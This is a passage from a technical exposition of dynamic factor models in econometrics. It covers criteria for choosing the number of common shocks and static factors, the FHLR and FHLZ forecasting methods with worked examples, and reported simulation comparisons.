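Onatski's test uses the ratio of the gap λₖ − λₖ₊₁ to the next gap, λₖ₊₁ − λₖ₊₂, with the eigenvalues in decreasing order. If all three eigenvalues are idiosyncratic, both gaps should be small and similar. If λₖ belongs to the last common shock, the first gap is much larger than the second. The test compares the largest ratio beyond a hypothesized number of shocks with critical values from random matrix theory. To estimate q, the user tests increasing numbers of shocks until the test no longer rejects. Onatski assumes that T grows faster than n. The user has to choose the frequency, the number of neighbouring frequencies to use in estimation and the significance level.

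In *Eigenvalue Ratio Estimators for the Number of Dynamic Factors*, Cavicchioli, Forni and colleagues (2016) remove most of these choices. Their difference ratio has the same form as Onatski's but uses eigenvalues summed over all frequencies, and they estimate q as the k with the largest ratio. They also try the plain ratio λ̄ₖ/λ̄ₖ₊₁, adapted from Seung Ahn and Alex Horenstein's method for static factors, and a related growth ratio.

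In the invented panel with n = 100, the plain ratio is 30/12 = 2.50 for k = 1 and 12/4.9 = 2.45 for k = 2, so it picks one shock. The difference ratio is 18/7.1 = 2.5 for k = 1 and 7.1/1.3 = 5.5 for k = 2, so it correctly picks two. It does better because idiosyncratic eigenvalues tend to lie close together, which makes its denominator small at k = 2. With n = 50, both methods pick one.

These ratio methods need no penalty or subpanels, but they always select at least one shock unless the user adds an artificial eigenvalue to allow for zero shocks. The consistency proof requires the large eigenvalues and the gaps between them to grow in proportion to n, and T to grow much faster than n. For the static version of the difference ratio, T has to grow faster than n².

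Cavicchioli and colleagues compared the methods in three sets of simulations, counting how often each found the true q.

| Simulation design | Best method |
|---|---|
| Hallin and Liška's, shocks with short-lived effects | Hallin and Liška's criterion overall |
| Onatski's, shocks with short-lived effects | Onatski's test |
| The same two designs, shocks with persistent effects | Difference ratio in most cases |
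| Cavicchioli and colleagues' own | Difference ratio in almost all cases |

The difference ratio ranked first in 78 of 98 configurations and never below third. Its largest shortfall was in panels with six shocks, 120 series and 240 observations, where it chose the correct number of shocks 83% of the time, compared with 95% for the Hallin and Liška criterion. The Hallin and Liška criterion did poorly when idiosyncratic variance was large. The plain and growth ratios never did better than the difference ratio overall.

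The count of 78 somewhat overstates the difference ratio's advantage, because each method did well in the design its own inventors chose. The evidence for the difference ratio is still fairly good, since this method stayed close to the best one in the other two designs and needs less tuning.

### The number of static factors

The number of static factors, r, usually exceeds the number of common shocks, q, because lags of the shocks count as separate static factors. Choosing r therefore requires its own criterion. The two-sided estimator requires only q, the static method only r, and the FHLR forecast both.

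The best-known criterion for r comes from Jushan Bai and Serena Ng (2002). One common version chooses the k that minimizes

ln V(k) + k × [(n + T)/(nT)] × ln(min(n, T)),

where V(k) is the average variance that k ordinary principal components leave unexplained. With 100 series and 100 observations, the penalty is 0.092 per factor, so another factor counts only if it reduces the unexplained variance by at least 8.8%. The penalty has the same arbitrary constant as before, here set to 1. Lucia Alessi, Matteo Barigozzi and Marco Capasso therefore added Hallin and Liška's search for a stable answer in 2010.

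Other methods for choosing r use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Ahn and Horenstein choose the r at which the ratio of neighbouring eigenvalues is largest. Onatski (2010) keeps factors up to the last gap between neighbouring eigenvalues that exceeds a threshold estimated from the smaller eigenvalues. According to *The Forecasting Performance of Dynamic Factor Models with Vintage Data* (Di Bonaventura, Forni and Pattarin, 2018), Onatski's method is consistent only if the idiosyncratic components are normally distributed, or if they are correlated over time or across series but not both. In Onatski's simulations, the method also worked well with both kinds of correlation.

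In simulations by Cavicchioli and colleagues, the static difference ratio performed better than Ahn and Horenstein's when the factors differed in strength, and worse when they were about equally strong. Barigozzi and Hallin warn that popular methods often select too many static factors, for example because some factors affect only part of the panel. They cite work by Barigozzi and Haeran Cho showing that selecting too many can make the principal components estimator inconsistent.

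If r is finite, one can also estimate q from the static factors. Bai and Ng (2007) fit a vector autoregression to the r estimated factors and estimate how many independent shocks drive its errors. This method does not apply when r is infinite, but the methods based on dynamic eigenvalues still do.

### How much the criteria disagree

Applied to the same data, the criteria can give very different answers. Cavicchioli and colleagues used 111 monthly US series from 1973 to 2011.

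| Method | Common shocks q | Static factors r |
|---|---|---|
| Hallin and Liška | 4 | – |
| Onatski's 2009 test | 3 | – |
| Difference ratio | 4 | 8 |
| Plain and growth ratios | 1 or 2 | 2 |

Taking q from the first row and r from the last would give four shocks but only two static factors, which is impossible in the usual static model. Earlier studies of US data range from two common shocks, in work by Domenico Giannone and co-authors, to seven, in work by Stock and Watson. Cavicchioli and colleagues consider one or two shocks implausible because economic models usually include several, such as shocks to demand, supply and policy. But a real shock can be too small to detect or to matter for a forecast.

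The number of shocks selected can also depend on the sample period. Hallin applied the Hallin and Liška criterion to 132 monthly US series. It clearly selected three shocks for 1960–1982 and one for 1983–2003, but for the whole period the choice between three and one was unclear. The two subperiods are about equally long, so sample size does not explain the difference. A change in the economy might explain it. If so, the whole sample violates the assumption of stationarity, and no single number of shocks describes it well.

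### Choosing by past forecast error

A forecaster could instead try several values of q or r on past data, forecasting each month from earlier observations only, and keep the value with the smallest mean squared error. One reason to do this is that a shock can be important in the panel but useless for forecasting. For example, a good criterion should count a white-noise shock that affects every series at once and then disappears, but such a shock doesn't help predict the next month. The best number for forecasting may also depend on the target and the horizon, whereas q is a property of the whole panel.

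Di Bonaventura and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They made 149 one-month-ahead forecasts of four US indicators from 107 series, using figures as first published. They chose q by the Hallin and Liška criterion and r by three methods. For two of the indicators, the table gives the MSFE, relative to that of an autoregression, for the FHLR forecast of the common component and for the simplest version of the static method.

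| Target and forecast | Bai and Ng | Onatski (2010) | Ahn and Horenstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, FHLR | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Industrial production, static | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Unemployment, FHLR | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Unemployment, static | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

For industrial production, whether the static forecast beats the autoregression depends on the method for choosing r. The best method also differs between the two forecasts, so a single criterion is unlikely to suit every use.

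These rankings come from the same months as the forecasts, so they don't show that using past errors would have led to better choices. Many of the differences are only a few percent, and in 149 months a handful of large errors, such as those around a recession, can reverse them. A forecaster who compares many combinations of q, r and bandwidth will also find some that did well by luck. For a fair test, the forecaster has to choose the values on one period and evaluate them on a later one, as Forni and co-authors did when they calibrated their methods for a US forecast comparison.

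## The one-sided forecast of 2005

The two-sided estimator needs observations from after the end of the sample, but the covariance matrices from the same spectral method do not. Forni, Hallin, Lippi and Reichlin used these matrices to build a forecast that needs only the latest observation of each series. It is usually called the FHLR forecast, after their initials. They circulated it in manuscripts of June 2002 and March 2003, and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the final version in 2005.

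### Two steps

In step one, the forecaster applies the spectral method with q common shocks. This gives Γ̂χₖ and Γ̂ξₖ, the estimated covariance matrices of the common and idiosyncratic components at lag k.

In step two, the forecaster looks for weighted sums of the current observations that contain as little idiosyncratic noise as possible. Let a be a row of n weights. In the sum axₜ, the common part has estimated variance aΓ̂χ₀a′ and the idiosyncratic part has estimated variance aΓ̂ξ₀a′. The weights Z₁ of the first generalized principal component maximize aΓ̂χ₀a′ among all weights with aΓ̂ξ₀a′ = 1. Each later component solves the same problem, with the extra condition that its idiosyncratic part is uncorrelated with those of the earlier components. The solutions satisfy

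ZⱼΓ̂χ₀ = νⱼ ZⱼΓ̂ξ₀,

which is called a generalized eigenvalue problem. The number νⱼ is the ratio of common to idiosyncratic variance in the j-th component. With the identity matrix in place of Γ̂ξ₀, this would be an ordinary eigenvalue problem. Generalized principal components therefore reduce to ordinary ones if the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated and all have the same variance.

The forecaster keeps the first r components, one for each static factor, and projects the future common components on them:

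forecast of χₜ₊ₕ = Γ̂χₕ Z′ (Z Γ̂₀ Z′)⁻¹ Z xₜ, at t = T.

This is the projection formula again.

- Z has r rows, the weights Z₁ to Zᵣ, so Zxₜ contains the r generalized principal components in the latest month.
- ZΓ̂₀Z′ is their r by r covariance matrix, where Γ̂₀ is the sample covariance matrix of the panel. It is the only matrix in this formula that has to be inverted, and it is small.
- Γ̂χₕZ′ is an n by r matrix with the covariances between each common component and the r weighted sums h months earlier. It uses only the common covariances because χ is uncorrelated with ξ at all leads and lags.

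The static method's formula for the common components has the same form, but its weights come from the ordinary eigenvectors of Γ̂₀, and it uses the sample autocovariances Γ̂ₕ of the observed series instead of Γ̂χₕ.

Replacing n observations with r sums discards no useful information if the covariances are known and the common components have exactly r static factors. The other n − r solutions of the generalized eigenvalue problem then have ν = 0, so they contain no common variance, and a forecast of χ based on all n current observations would give them no weight. Giovannelli, Lippi and Proietti (2023), in *Band-Pass Filtering with High-Dimensional Time Series*, prove that the best linear estimate of the current common component from a finite panel likewise depends on the data only through the r generalized principal components.

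When the covariances are known, these estimates have the smallest error variance of any linear estimates for each series separately, so the comparison with ordinary principal components can't depend on how one weights the errors of different series, although Giovannelli and colleagues say it does. With estimated covariances, either method could be more accurate.

### Weighting series by their noise

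In practice, Forni and colleagues set the estimated correlations between different idiosyncratic components to zero. This replaces Γ̂ξ₀ with a diagonal matrix D that keeps only its variances. The generalized principal components are then ordinary principal components of rescaled series.

To see this, divide each series by its idiosyncratic standard deviation, so that the panel becomes D⁻¹ᐟ²xₜ. The idiosyncratic covariance matrix is now the identity, and the common one is D⁻¹ᐟ²Γ̂χ₀D⁻¹ᐟ². If Zⱼ solves the generalized problem, then vⱼ = ZⱼD¹ᐟ² satisfies

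vⱼ (D⁻¹ᐟ²Γ̂χ₀D⁻¹ᐟ²) = νⱼ vⱼ,

so vⱼ is an ordinary eigenvector. Adding the identity matrix for the idiosyncratic part raises every eigenvalue by one and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The principal component of the rescaled series is vⱼD⁻¹ᐟ²xₜ = Zⱼxₜ, the generalized principal component of the original series. The equality is exact when the covariance matrix of the panel is Γ̂χ₀ + D. The sample covariance matrix differs from this sum by the correlations that the forecaster has set to zero.

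Applying the static method to the rescaled series gives the weighted sums that Forni and colleagues use. They conclude that it also gives their whole forecast, but it does not, because their forecast uses Γ̂χₕ where the static method uses Γ̂ₕ.

The usual standardization divides each series by its total standard deviation, which only partly corrects for differences in noise. Suppose twenty series load one shock with coefficient 1 and have unrelated noise, with variance 0.1 in ten of them and 1 in the other ten. When each combination of the series is scaled so that the shock has coefficient 1, the noise variance is 0.028 for the plain average, 0.017 for the first principal component of the standardized series, and 0.009 for the first generalized principal component. The generalized component gives each less noisy series ten times the weight of a noisier one, while the standardized component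 gives it less than twice the weight of a noisier one. If all twenty series had the same noise variance, the three combinations would be identical.

In the abstract of the published article, Forni and colleagues describe the method as weighting the variables by their estimated signal-to-noise ratio. The gain from this weighting depends on estimating the idiosyncratic variances well. If a noisy series happens to look clean in a short sample, it gets too much weight.

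### Setting the idiosyncratic correlations to zero

The model allows idiosyncratic components to be correlated, but Forni and colleagues found in simulations that ignoring the estimated correlations clearly improved the forecasts when n was large relative to T, even if the true correlations were not zero.

They explain this by counting errors. An n by n matrix has n² − n off-diagonal entries, and estimating each one adds sampling error, even when its true value is zero, so the total error grows like n². Setting them all to zero causes errors only where the true covariance is not zero. The sum of these squared covariances can grow no faster than n, because the eigenvalues of the idiosyncratic covariance matrix stay bounded.

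Suppose the idiosyncratic components are white noise with variance 1, each has a correlation of 0.8 with exactly one other, and we could observe them directly. Each estimated covariance then has an error variance of about 1/T. With n = 200 series and T = 50 observations, the 39,800 off-diagonal entries have a total squared error of about 800, while setting them to zero gives 200 × 0.64 = 128. With 20 series and 50 observations, estimating gives a total of about 8 and setting to zero gives about 13, so the estimates are better. In this example, setting the covariances to zero gives a smaller error once n exceeds roughly two thirds of T.

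The spectral method also creates false correlations. In the two-group panel with n = 20, it finds a covariance of −0.05 between any two idiosyncratic components in the same group, even in an infinitely long sample. This is the main reason it estimates the variance of the group's total noise at 5 instead of 10. Setting the covariances to zero raises the estimate to 9.5.

### Forecasting the two-group panel

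The two-group panel with n = 20 illustrates the formula. Its two generalized principal components are, up to scale, the sum of the ten leading series, which load on uₜ, and the sum of the ten lagging series, which load on uₜ₋₁. Each sum has common variance 100 and idiosyncratic variance 10.

Next month's common component of every lagging series is uₜ, which the leading series already contain today. Their sum equals 10uₜ plus noise of variance 10. It has variance 110 and covariance 10 with uₜ, so the best forecast is the sum divided by 11. The error variance is

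1 − 10²/110 = 1/11,

or about 0.09. The sum of the lagging series gets no weight because it contains only the older shock uₜ₋₁. A univariate forecast has an error variance of 1, because each series is white noise.

A common component can be impossible to forecast even when it is easy to estimate. For the leading series, next month's common component is the new shock uₜ₊₁, so the corresponding entries of Γχ₁ are zero and the forecast is zero too. The forecast's error variance is 1 however many series the panel has.

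These calculations use the true projection coefficients. The next table instead uses the covariances that each method would give in an infinitely long sample with n = 20 and no limit on the bandwidth. Its entries are error variances. The shock uₜ is both next month's component of the lagging series and this month's component of the leading series.

| Method | Next month, lagging series | This month, leading series |
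|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| FHLR | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Static | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| Two-sided filter without its missing terms | 0.275 | 0.275 |

FHLR largely solves the end-of-sample problem, but so does the static method. For the current month, the static method counts the whole average of the ten leading series as common, including its noise, so its error is larger than FHLR's. FHLR multiplies the average by 0.955, halfway between the static method's 1 and the ideal 0.909. For next month, the static method uses covariances between different months. White noise does not affect these, so in this panel the static method gives exactly the right coefficients. FHLR overstates the relevant covariances by 5% because some idiosyncratic variance remains in its estimate of the common part.

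FHLR has no forecasting advantage in this panel when the covariances are exact and the series have equal noise. In other panels, it can forecast better by weighting series according to their noise. It may also estimate the covariances more accurately in short samples, because the spectral method combines information from all lags.

Forni and colleagues studied estimates of the current common component in their panel of 20 series with unequal loadings. FHLR was better than the static method but lost a large part of the two-sided estimator's advantage, because step two uses observations from only one date and so has ten observations of each shock instead of twenty. FHLR's gain over the static method was smallest when the loadings were nearly equal, since unequal weights then bring little benefit.

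### Why the forecast is consistent

Forni and colleagues prove that, for any given series and horizon, the FHLR forecast converges in probability to the projection of the future common component on the true static factors at time T. The sample length that guarantees a given accuracy may depend on n, so the result gives no rate of convergence and does not cover every way in which n and T can grow together. Besides stationarity, some conditions on moments, and the eigenvalue conditions that define the model, the proof has these premises:

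- The number of static factors is finite, r = q(s + 1) for loadings with at most s lags, and past static factors add nothing to the forecast.
- The r-th largest eigenvalue of the common components' covariance matrix diverges as n grows, so every static factor is pervasive, including those that are lags of others.
- The smallest eigenvalue of the idiosyncratic covariance matrix implied by the spectral method stays above some positive number.

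The proof begins with a panel of n series whose spectral density matrix is known. For finite n, the spectral method separates the common and idiosyncratic components only approximately, but the error changes the eigenvalues of the common covariance matrix by at most a bounded amount. The r-th of these eigenvalues therefore diverges as n grows, while the eigenvalues of the idiosyncratic covariance matrix stay bounded. If δ is an upper bound on the idiosyncratic eigenvalues, νᵣ is at least the r-th common eigenvalue divided by δ, so νᵣ also diverges.

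Each generalized principal component has total variance 1 + νⱼ, so dividing its weights by √(1 + νⱼ) gives it variance 1. The sum of the squared weights is bounded before this rescaling, by the third premise, and tends to zero after it. The rescaled component is therefore an average in the sense of the representation theorem, and its idiosyncratic part vanishes in the limit. The r rescaled components are also uncorrelated with each other, so they remain linearly independent in the limit. They then span the same space as the r static factors, and projecting on them gives the same forecast.

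The last step uses covariances estimated from the sample. As T grows with n fixed, these estimates and the resulting forecast coefficients converge to their counterparts in the first step.

The consistency proof still works if one replaces Γ̂ξ₀ with another positive definite matrix, provided that it converges as T grows and the eigenvalues of its limit stay between two positive bounds. Setting the correlations to zero therefore preserves consistency. The identity matrix also meets these conditions, so the proof covers the static method too. Since both methods are consistent, the case for preferring FHLR depends on how they perform in finite panels.

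### When the premises fail

The first premise fails if shocks fade at a different rate in every series, as in the earlier example χᵢₜ = uₜ/(1 − dᵢL). Next month's common component is uₜ₊₁ + dᵢχᵢₜ, so a forecast based on the true χᵢₜ would miss only the new shock and have an error variance of 1. A forecast based on only the three static factors from that example has an error variance of 1.06 for a series with dᵢ = 0.9, but about 12.8 for one with dᵢ = 0.98, which is about half the variance of that series' common component.

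The forecast can still be accurate when the premise of pervasive lags fails. Suppose series 1 responds to the shock a month late and the other 19 series respond at once. Γχ₁ captures how today's values of the other series are related to next month's value of series 1, so the FHLR formula with a single static factor can forecast series 1 with an error variance close to 1/20.

If series 1 instead responds two months late, its next common component is uₜ₋₁. A forecast from last month's observations of the other 19 series would have the same error variance of 1/20. But the FHLR forecast is a weighted sum of this month's observations, which contain only uₜ in the other series and uₜ₋₂ in series 1. The forecast is therefore zero, and its error variance is 1. The spectral method detects the two-month delay in step one, but step two cannot use it.

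In the earlier chain, where each series responds one month after the previous one, the problem affects the whole panel because averages across series at a single date have no predictive power. *The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models* lists the 2005 article among those whose assumptions rule out a weak common component.

A forecaster can fix the problem in the two-month example by adding last month's observations to the panel in step two. Forni and colleagues show how to do this for any number of lags in their 2002 manuscript. The consistency results carry over with small changes, but they found no significant improvement in their empirical work. This is consistent with the small weak components in Gersing's European panels, though the average loss over many series can be small even when a few series have large losses.

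Another criticism is that the weighted sums are chosen to have the most common variance in the current month, so they may not be the best predictors of a particular series next month. In the two-group panel, the sum of the lagging series has as much common variance as the sum of the leading ones but is useless for forecasting. This does no harm if the forecaster keeps both sums, but with r = 1 only one is kept, and the selection criterion does not favor the useful one.

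Peña and Yohai (2025), in *Forecasting High Dimensional Time Series with Dynamic Dimension Reduction*, instead choose the weights on current and past observations to minimize forecast errors directly. Their weights can differ by horizon. They need to penalize large weights because a search over hundreds of series and their lags can easily fit noise. FHLR avoids that search by using the structure of the factor model, which helps only if that structure is roughly right.

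### Simulations

The following results come from the March 2003 manuscript. Forni and colleagues simulated 1,000 panels for each combination of design, n and T. There were four designs, and n and T each took the values 20, 50, 100 and 200. Both methods forecast one step ahead and used known values of q and r. In all four designs, the idiosyncratic components were white noise and had on average the same variance as the common components.

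1. No lags: each series loads one variable fₜ at time t only, where fₜ = 0.5fₜ₋₁ + uₜ.
2. Two shocks: each series loads two white-noise shocks at lags 0 to 3, with random coefficients.
3. Three groups, unequal noise: one third of the series load fₜ, fₜ₋₁ and fₜ₋₂, and the other two thirds load the same variables with an extra delay of one or two months. The share of noise varies across series, and neighbouring idiosyncratic components have a correlation of 0.5.
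4. Three groups, equal noise: the common components are as in the third design, but noise accounts for half the variance of every series and is uncorrelated across series.

For T = 100, the table reports average squared errors as a share of the common variance. The last column is for in-sample estimates of the common components, which use the same formula with h = 0. Each cell gives the error for FHLR first and the static method second.

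| Design | Forecast, n = 50 | Forecast, n = 200 | Within sample, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lags | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.785 / 0.782 | 0.023 / 0.033 |
| Two shocks | 0.394 / 0.443 | 0.340 / 0.351 | 0.124 / 0.211 |
| Three groups, unequal noise | 0.394 / 0.409 | 0.196 / 0.194 | 0.092 / 0.318 |
| Three groups, equal noise | 0.419 / 0.418 | 0.203 / 0.191 | 0.102 / 0.269 |

Much of the forecast error is unavoidable because next month's shock is unknown. In the design without lags, this shock accounts for 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the common variance, so both methods are close to the best possible result. Their averages never differ by more than 0.007 in this design, and each method is ahead about half the time. The averages have standard errors of about 0.03, so the methods are practically tied.

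With two shocks, the newest values account for about a quarter of the common variance. Subtracting this unavoidable 0.25 from the errors at n = 50 leaves 0.144 for FHLR and 0.193 for the static method, so FHLR's avoidable error is about a quarter smaller. FHLR had smaller errors at all 16 panel sizes in this design. The gaps were largest in small panels. With 20 series and 50 observations, for example, the error was 0.651 for FHLR and 0.745 for the static method.

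This design also has the most static factors, eight. The static forecast in effect regresses each series on eight estimated factors, and the coefficients are imprecise in a short sample. FHLR derives the corresponding covariances from a spectral density matrix with only two common shocks, which probably makes them more precise. Forni and colleagues likewise attribute much of the gain in the three-group designs to better estimates of the projection coefficients, and less to better weighted sums.

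In the three-group designs, FHLR is clearly better in small panels. With 50 series and 20 observations, its error is 0.668 against the static method's 0.775 when noise is unequal, and 0.689 against 0.782 when it is equal. The advantage disappears as the panel grows. With unequal noise, the static method has a slightly lower error at two of the 16 sizes, both with 200 series. With equal noise, it has a lower error at six sizes: the four with at least 100 series and 100 observations, 200 series with 50 observations, and 50 series with 100 observations.

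The static method outperforms FHLR by the most, 0.275 against 0.293, with equal noise, 200 series and 50 observations. Forni and colleagues' summary that FHLR performs better in both three-group designs is therefore too broad for forecasts from large panels.

The bandwidth is one likely reason. They used M = 10 with T = 100, which shrinks the estimated covariances between different months, and adding series doesn't undo this. In the two-group panel, as series were added, the static method's coefficient on uₜ would approach the right value, while the same bandwidth would keep the FHLR coefficient about 5% too low.

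Within the sample, FHLR has a much larger advantage. Its error is less than a third of the static method's in the third design at n = 50. The two-group panel showed the same contrast between estimating and forecasting. The static method's estimates of the current common components keep all the noise of its components, but this noise is white, so it does not bias the forecasts. Idiosyncratic components in real data are often persistent, and none of the four designs tests that case.

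FHLR had a clearer advantage in the June 2002 manuscript, where it was ahead at every panel size in three designs with 400 replications each. All three designs had lags of at least three months, unlike the design in which the methods later tied, which had none. The 2002 error measure also compared each forecast with the best possible forecast instead of the actual outcome. This leaves out the unavoidable error and makes the same difference between methods look larger, so the numbers in the two manuscripts are not comparable.

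Assuming that q and r are known probably favours FHLR, because mistakes in choosing q or the bandwidth would increase only its errors. The 2003 manuscript gives s = 1 for the design without lags and s = 5 for the third design, but the equations imply 0 and 4. If the simulations used the stated values, r was too high by one in these designs, and both methods used one static factor too many.

Forni and colleagues recommend FHLR for forecasting when series differ substantially in how late they respond to the common shocks, especially when they also differ in their share of noise. They suggest checking the correlations between series at different lags for such delays, and using the simpler static method for a first assessment.

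## Forecasting without a finite set of static factors

The FHLR forecast requires a finite number of static factors and uses only the latest observation of each series. Mario Forni, Marc Hallin, Marco Lippi and Paolo Zaffaroni removed both restrictions with a one-sided forecast known by their initials, FHLZ. *Dynamic factor models with infinite-dimensional factor spaces* (Forni, Hallin and colleagues, 2015) derives the underlying representation from earlier results by Brian Anderson and Manfred Deistler. A companion paper, *Dynamic Factor Models with Infinite-Dimensional Factor Space* (Forni, Hallin and colleagues, 2015; final version 2017), adds the asymptotic theory and simulations.

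The method still needs a finite number of common shocks, and each dynamic loading must be a ratio of two finite polynomials in the lag operator, such as (1 + 0.5L)/(1 − 0.8L). Such loadings allow a shock to fade at a different rate in every series, in which case no finite set of static factors exists, but they don't allow long memory.

### Why q + 1 series are enough

Consider two common components that depend on a single shock with variance 1:

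χ₁ₜ = uₜ and χ₂ₜ = uₜ + 2uₜ₋₁.

The past of χ₂ alone does not reveal the shock. Solving for it gives uₜ = χ₂,ₜ − 2χ₂,ₜ₋₁ + 4χ₂,ₜ₋₂ − …, where the weights double with every month. The autocovariances of χ₂ are 5 at lag 0 and 2 at lag 1, the same as those of vₜ + 0.5vₜ₋₁, where v is white noise with variance 4. The best linear forecast of χ₂ from its own past therefore has an error variance of 4, although next month's shock contributes only 1. Using both components solves the problem, because

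χ₂,ₜ = 2χ₁,ₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

One lag of the pair is enough, and the error variance falls to 1.

The shock doesn't have to be recoverable from either component alone, because two different combinations of uₜ and uₜ₋₁ are enough to solve for both. In *Inferential Theory for Generalized Dynamic Factor Models*, Barigozzi, Hallin and colleagues (2023) work out the general case with one shock and one lag, where the pair always has an autoregression with one lag unless the loadings of the two series are proportional.

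Comparing the number of variables with the number of unknowns shows why q + 1 is the right block size. Suppose each of q shocks affects the series for up to s months after it occurs. The last m months of k common components give km variables, which depend on q(m + s) unknown shocks from m + s months. If k = q, there are always too few variables, but if k = q + 1, the two numbers are equal at m = qs and one can normally solve for every shock. The last qs months of the block then determine the predictable part of next month's values exactly.

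Forni and colleagues prove the result for loadings that are ratios of polynomials. If the numerators have degree at most s₁ and the denominators at most s₂, any q + 1 common components have an autoregression with at most qs₁ + q²s₂ lags,

A(L)χₜ = Ruₜ,

where χₜ now contains only those q + 1 components and the matrix R contains their immediate responses to the q shocks. Statisticians call such an autoregression singular because its q + 1 errors come from only q shocks. The result is generic, meaning that it holds for all parameter values outside a set of zero volume. Proportional loadings are one of the exceptions.

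### The algorithm

Barigozzi and Hallin set out the estimation step by step. With the forecast added at the end, the procedure is as follows.

1. Estimate the autocovariance matrices Γ̂χₖ of the common components by the spectral method with q common shocks, as for the FHLR forecast.

2. Divide the n series into blocks of q + 1. If some series are left over, add them to the last block.

3. For each block, take the corresponding entries of the matrices Γ̂χₖ and compute the coefficients of a small autoregression. With one lag, the coefficient matrix is Γ̂χ₁(Γ̂χ₀)⁻¹. A criterion such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra coefficients, selects the number of lags.

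4. Combine the blocks into one filter Â(L) and apply it to the observed panel, ẑₜ = Â(L)xₜ.

5. Compute the first q ordinary principal components of ẑ. They give the estimated shocks ûₜ and immediate responses R̂.

6. Invert the autoregressions to get the responses at all lags, B̂(L) = Â(L)⁻¹R̂ = B̂₀ + B̂₁L + B̂₂L² + …

7. Forecast the common components h months ahead by
 χ̂ at T + h = B̂ₕû_T + B̂ₕ₊₁û_T₋₁ + B̂ₕ₊₂û_T₋₂ + …

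The forecast leaves out the shocks between T + 1 and T + h because nobody can predict them. Forni and colleagues write the formula for one month ahead and, in their simulations, cut off the responses after 60 lags. Barigozzi and Hallin fit a separate autoregression to each estimated idiosyncratic component, x − χ̂.

Step four turns the dynamic model into a static one. In the population, the filtered panel is zₜ = Ruₜ + A(L)ξₜ, so every filtered series loads only the current month's shocks, and there are exactly q static factors. The filtered noise A(L)ξₜ is still idiosyncratic because each of its entries combines only q + 1 series. The filter uses no future observations, so the shocks are available up to month T.

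For example, take 50 pairs of series with the common components uₜ and uₜ + 2uₜ₋₁, and add unrelated white noise with variance 1 to each series. The filter leaves the first series of a pair unchanged and replaces the second by

x₂,ₜ − 2x₁,ₜ₋₁ = uₜ + ξ₂,ₜ − 2ξ₁,ₜ₋₁.

All 100 filtered series now contain uₜ with coefficient 1. The noise has variance 1 in half of them and 5 in the other half. Their average, which is close to the first principal component, is uₜ plus noise of variance 0.03. The forecast for the second series of each pair is 2û_T, so the forecast error variance of its common component is 1.12, of which 1 is unavoidable.

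The blocks also keep the number of coefficients small. With n = 100, q = 4 and one lag, there are 20 blocks with 25 coefficients each, or 500 in total, compared with 10,000 in an ordinary vector autoregression.

### How the grouping affects the forecast

The two-sided estimator gives the same result whatever the order of the series, but FHLZ does not, because the autoregression for a series uses only the other members of its block. Some partners are much better than others. With uₜ + 2uₜ₋₁ and uₜ + 3uₜ₋₁ as a pair, the filter for the first series is

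x₁,ₜ − 6x₁,ₜ₋₁ + 4x₂,ₜ₋₁,

which contains the shock uₜ with variance 1 and noise with variance 53. If the second loading is uₜ + 2.1uₜ₋₁ instead, the coefficients 6 and 4 become 42 and 40, and the noise variance rises to 3,365. Such a filter also magnifies any error in the estimated covariances.

The two-group panel, in which half the series respond to a shock at once and half a month later, is a case of exactly proportional loadings. If a lagging series has a leading partner, the autoregression links the two and the forecast for next month is û_T. If its partner is also lagging, neither series has responded to the newest shock yet, and the forecast is zero. About half of randomly chosen partners in a large panel are leading, so the forecast averaged over many random groupings is about half the shock, with an error variance of 0.25. The truncated two-sided filter has the same error in the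 limit, while the errors of the FHLR and static forecasts go to zero.

Exact copies are rare in real data, so this is an extreme case. But macroeconomic panels contain many closely related series, and a block of them can be a poor basis for an autoregression.

Forni and colleagues recommend computing the forecast for several random orderings of the panel and averaging the results. Trying every grouping is impossible because there are about 10⁴⁸ ways to divide 60 series into blocks of three. In their simulations, the average stabilized after about ten orderings with 60 series and 120 observations, and after five with 240 series and 480 observations.

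The squared error of a mean is never larger than the mean of the squared errors, so averaging over orderings does not increase the error on average. In the simulations, using 30 orderings instead of one reduced the squared error of the estimated responses from 0.41 to 0.32 of their total sum of squares for 60 series and 120 observations, and from 0.93 to 0.66 for 30 series and 60 observations. A method based on static factors had an error of 0.86 in the latter panels, which were the smallest, so FHLZ was more accurate there only with averaging.

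Averaging the shocks and responses instead of the forecasts requires first rotating the shocks from each ordering so that they match. Barigozzi and Hallin do this by keeping the same q series in every partition and requiring those series' immediate responses to the shocks to form a triangular matrix. Neither kind of averaging removes errors that all orderings share, such as a wrong choice of q.

### Assumptions and rates

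The theory in the companion paper adds several conditions to those of the generalized model.

- The common shocks are independent over time, not merely uncorrelated, and have slightly more than four finite moments.
- The q largest dynamic eigenvalues of the common components grow in proportion to n at every frequency, and they stay apart from each other. This excludes weak factors and panels of needlessly differenced series.
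- Each shock affects many series in the month in which it occurs.
- The covariance matrices that the block autoregressions invert have determinants above some positive number, the same for all blocks.

The last condition fails whenever r = q. For example, if all common components are multiples of one variable, any two of them are perfectly correlated, so a block of two has a singular covariance matrix. Forni and colleagues therefore left the r = q case out of their simulations.

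The number of lags is a practical difficulty. With four shocks and s₁ = s₂ = 1, the theory allows for up to 20 lags. A block of five series would then have 500 coefficients, too many for the usual sample. Choosing the lag length with a criterion such as BIC will normally give far fewer lags, so the fitted autoregression is an approximation.

Under these conditions, the estimated covariances, autoregressive coefficients, responses and shocks all converge to their true values, up to the rotation or sign of the shocks. The errors shrink at least as fast as the larger of

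1/√n and √(M log M/T),

where M is the bandwidth of the spectral estimate and must grow faster than T¹ᐟ³. The second term therefore shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/T¹ᐟ³, so halving it takes more than eight times as many months. With the common rule M = √T it takes more than sixteen times as many. On the other hand, neither term increases with n. The known bounds for the two-sided estimator require T to grow at least as fast as n, but FHLZ is consistent however n and T grow relative to each other.

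These results hold for one month at a time. Barigozzi and Hallin prove that the estimated shocks converge uniformly over all months from 1 to T, including the last. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound is the largest of M/√T, 1/M and 1/√n, so it shrinks no faster than T⁻¹ᐟ⁴. The proof requires stronger limits on extreme values, and M must grow more slowly than √T. They use the result to construct one-step-ahead prediction intervals for stock returns.

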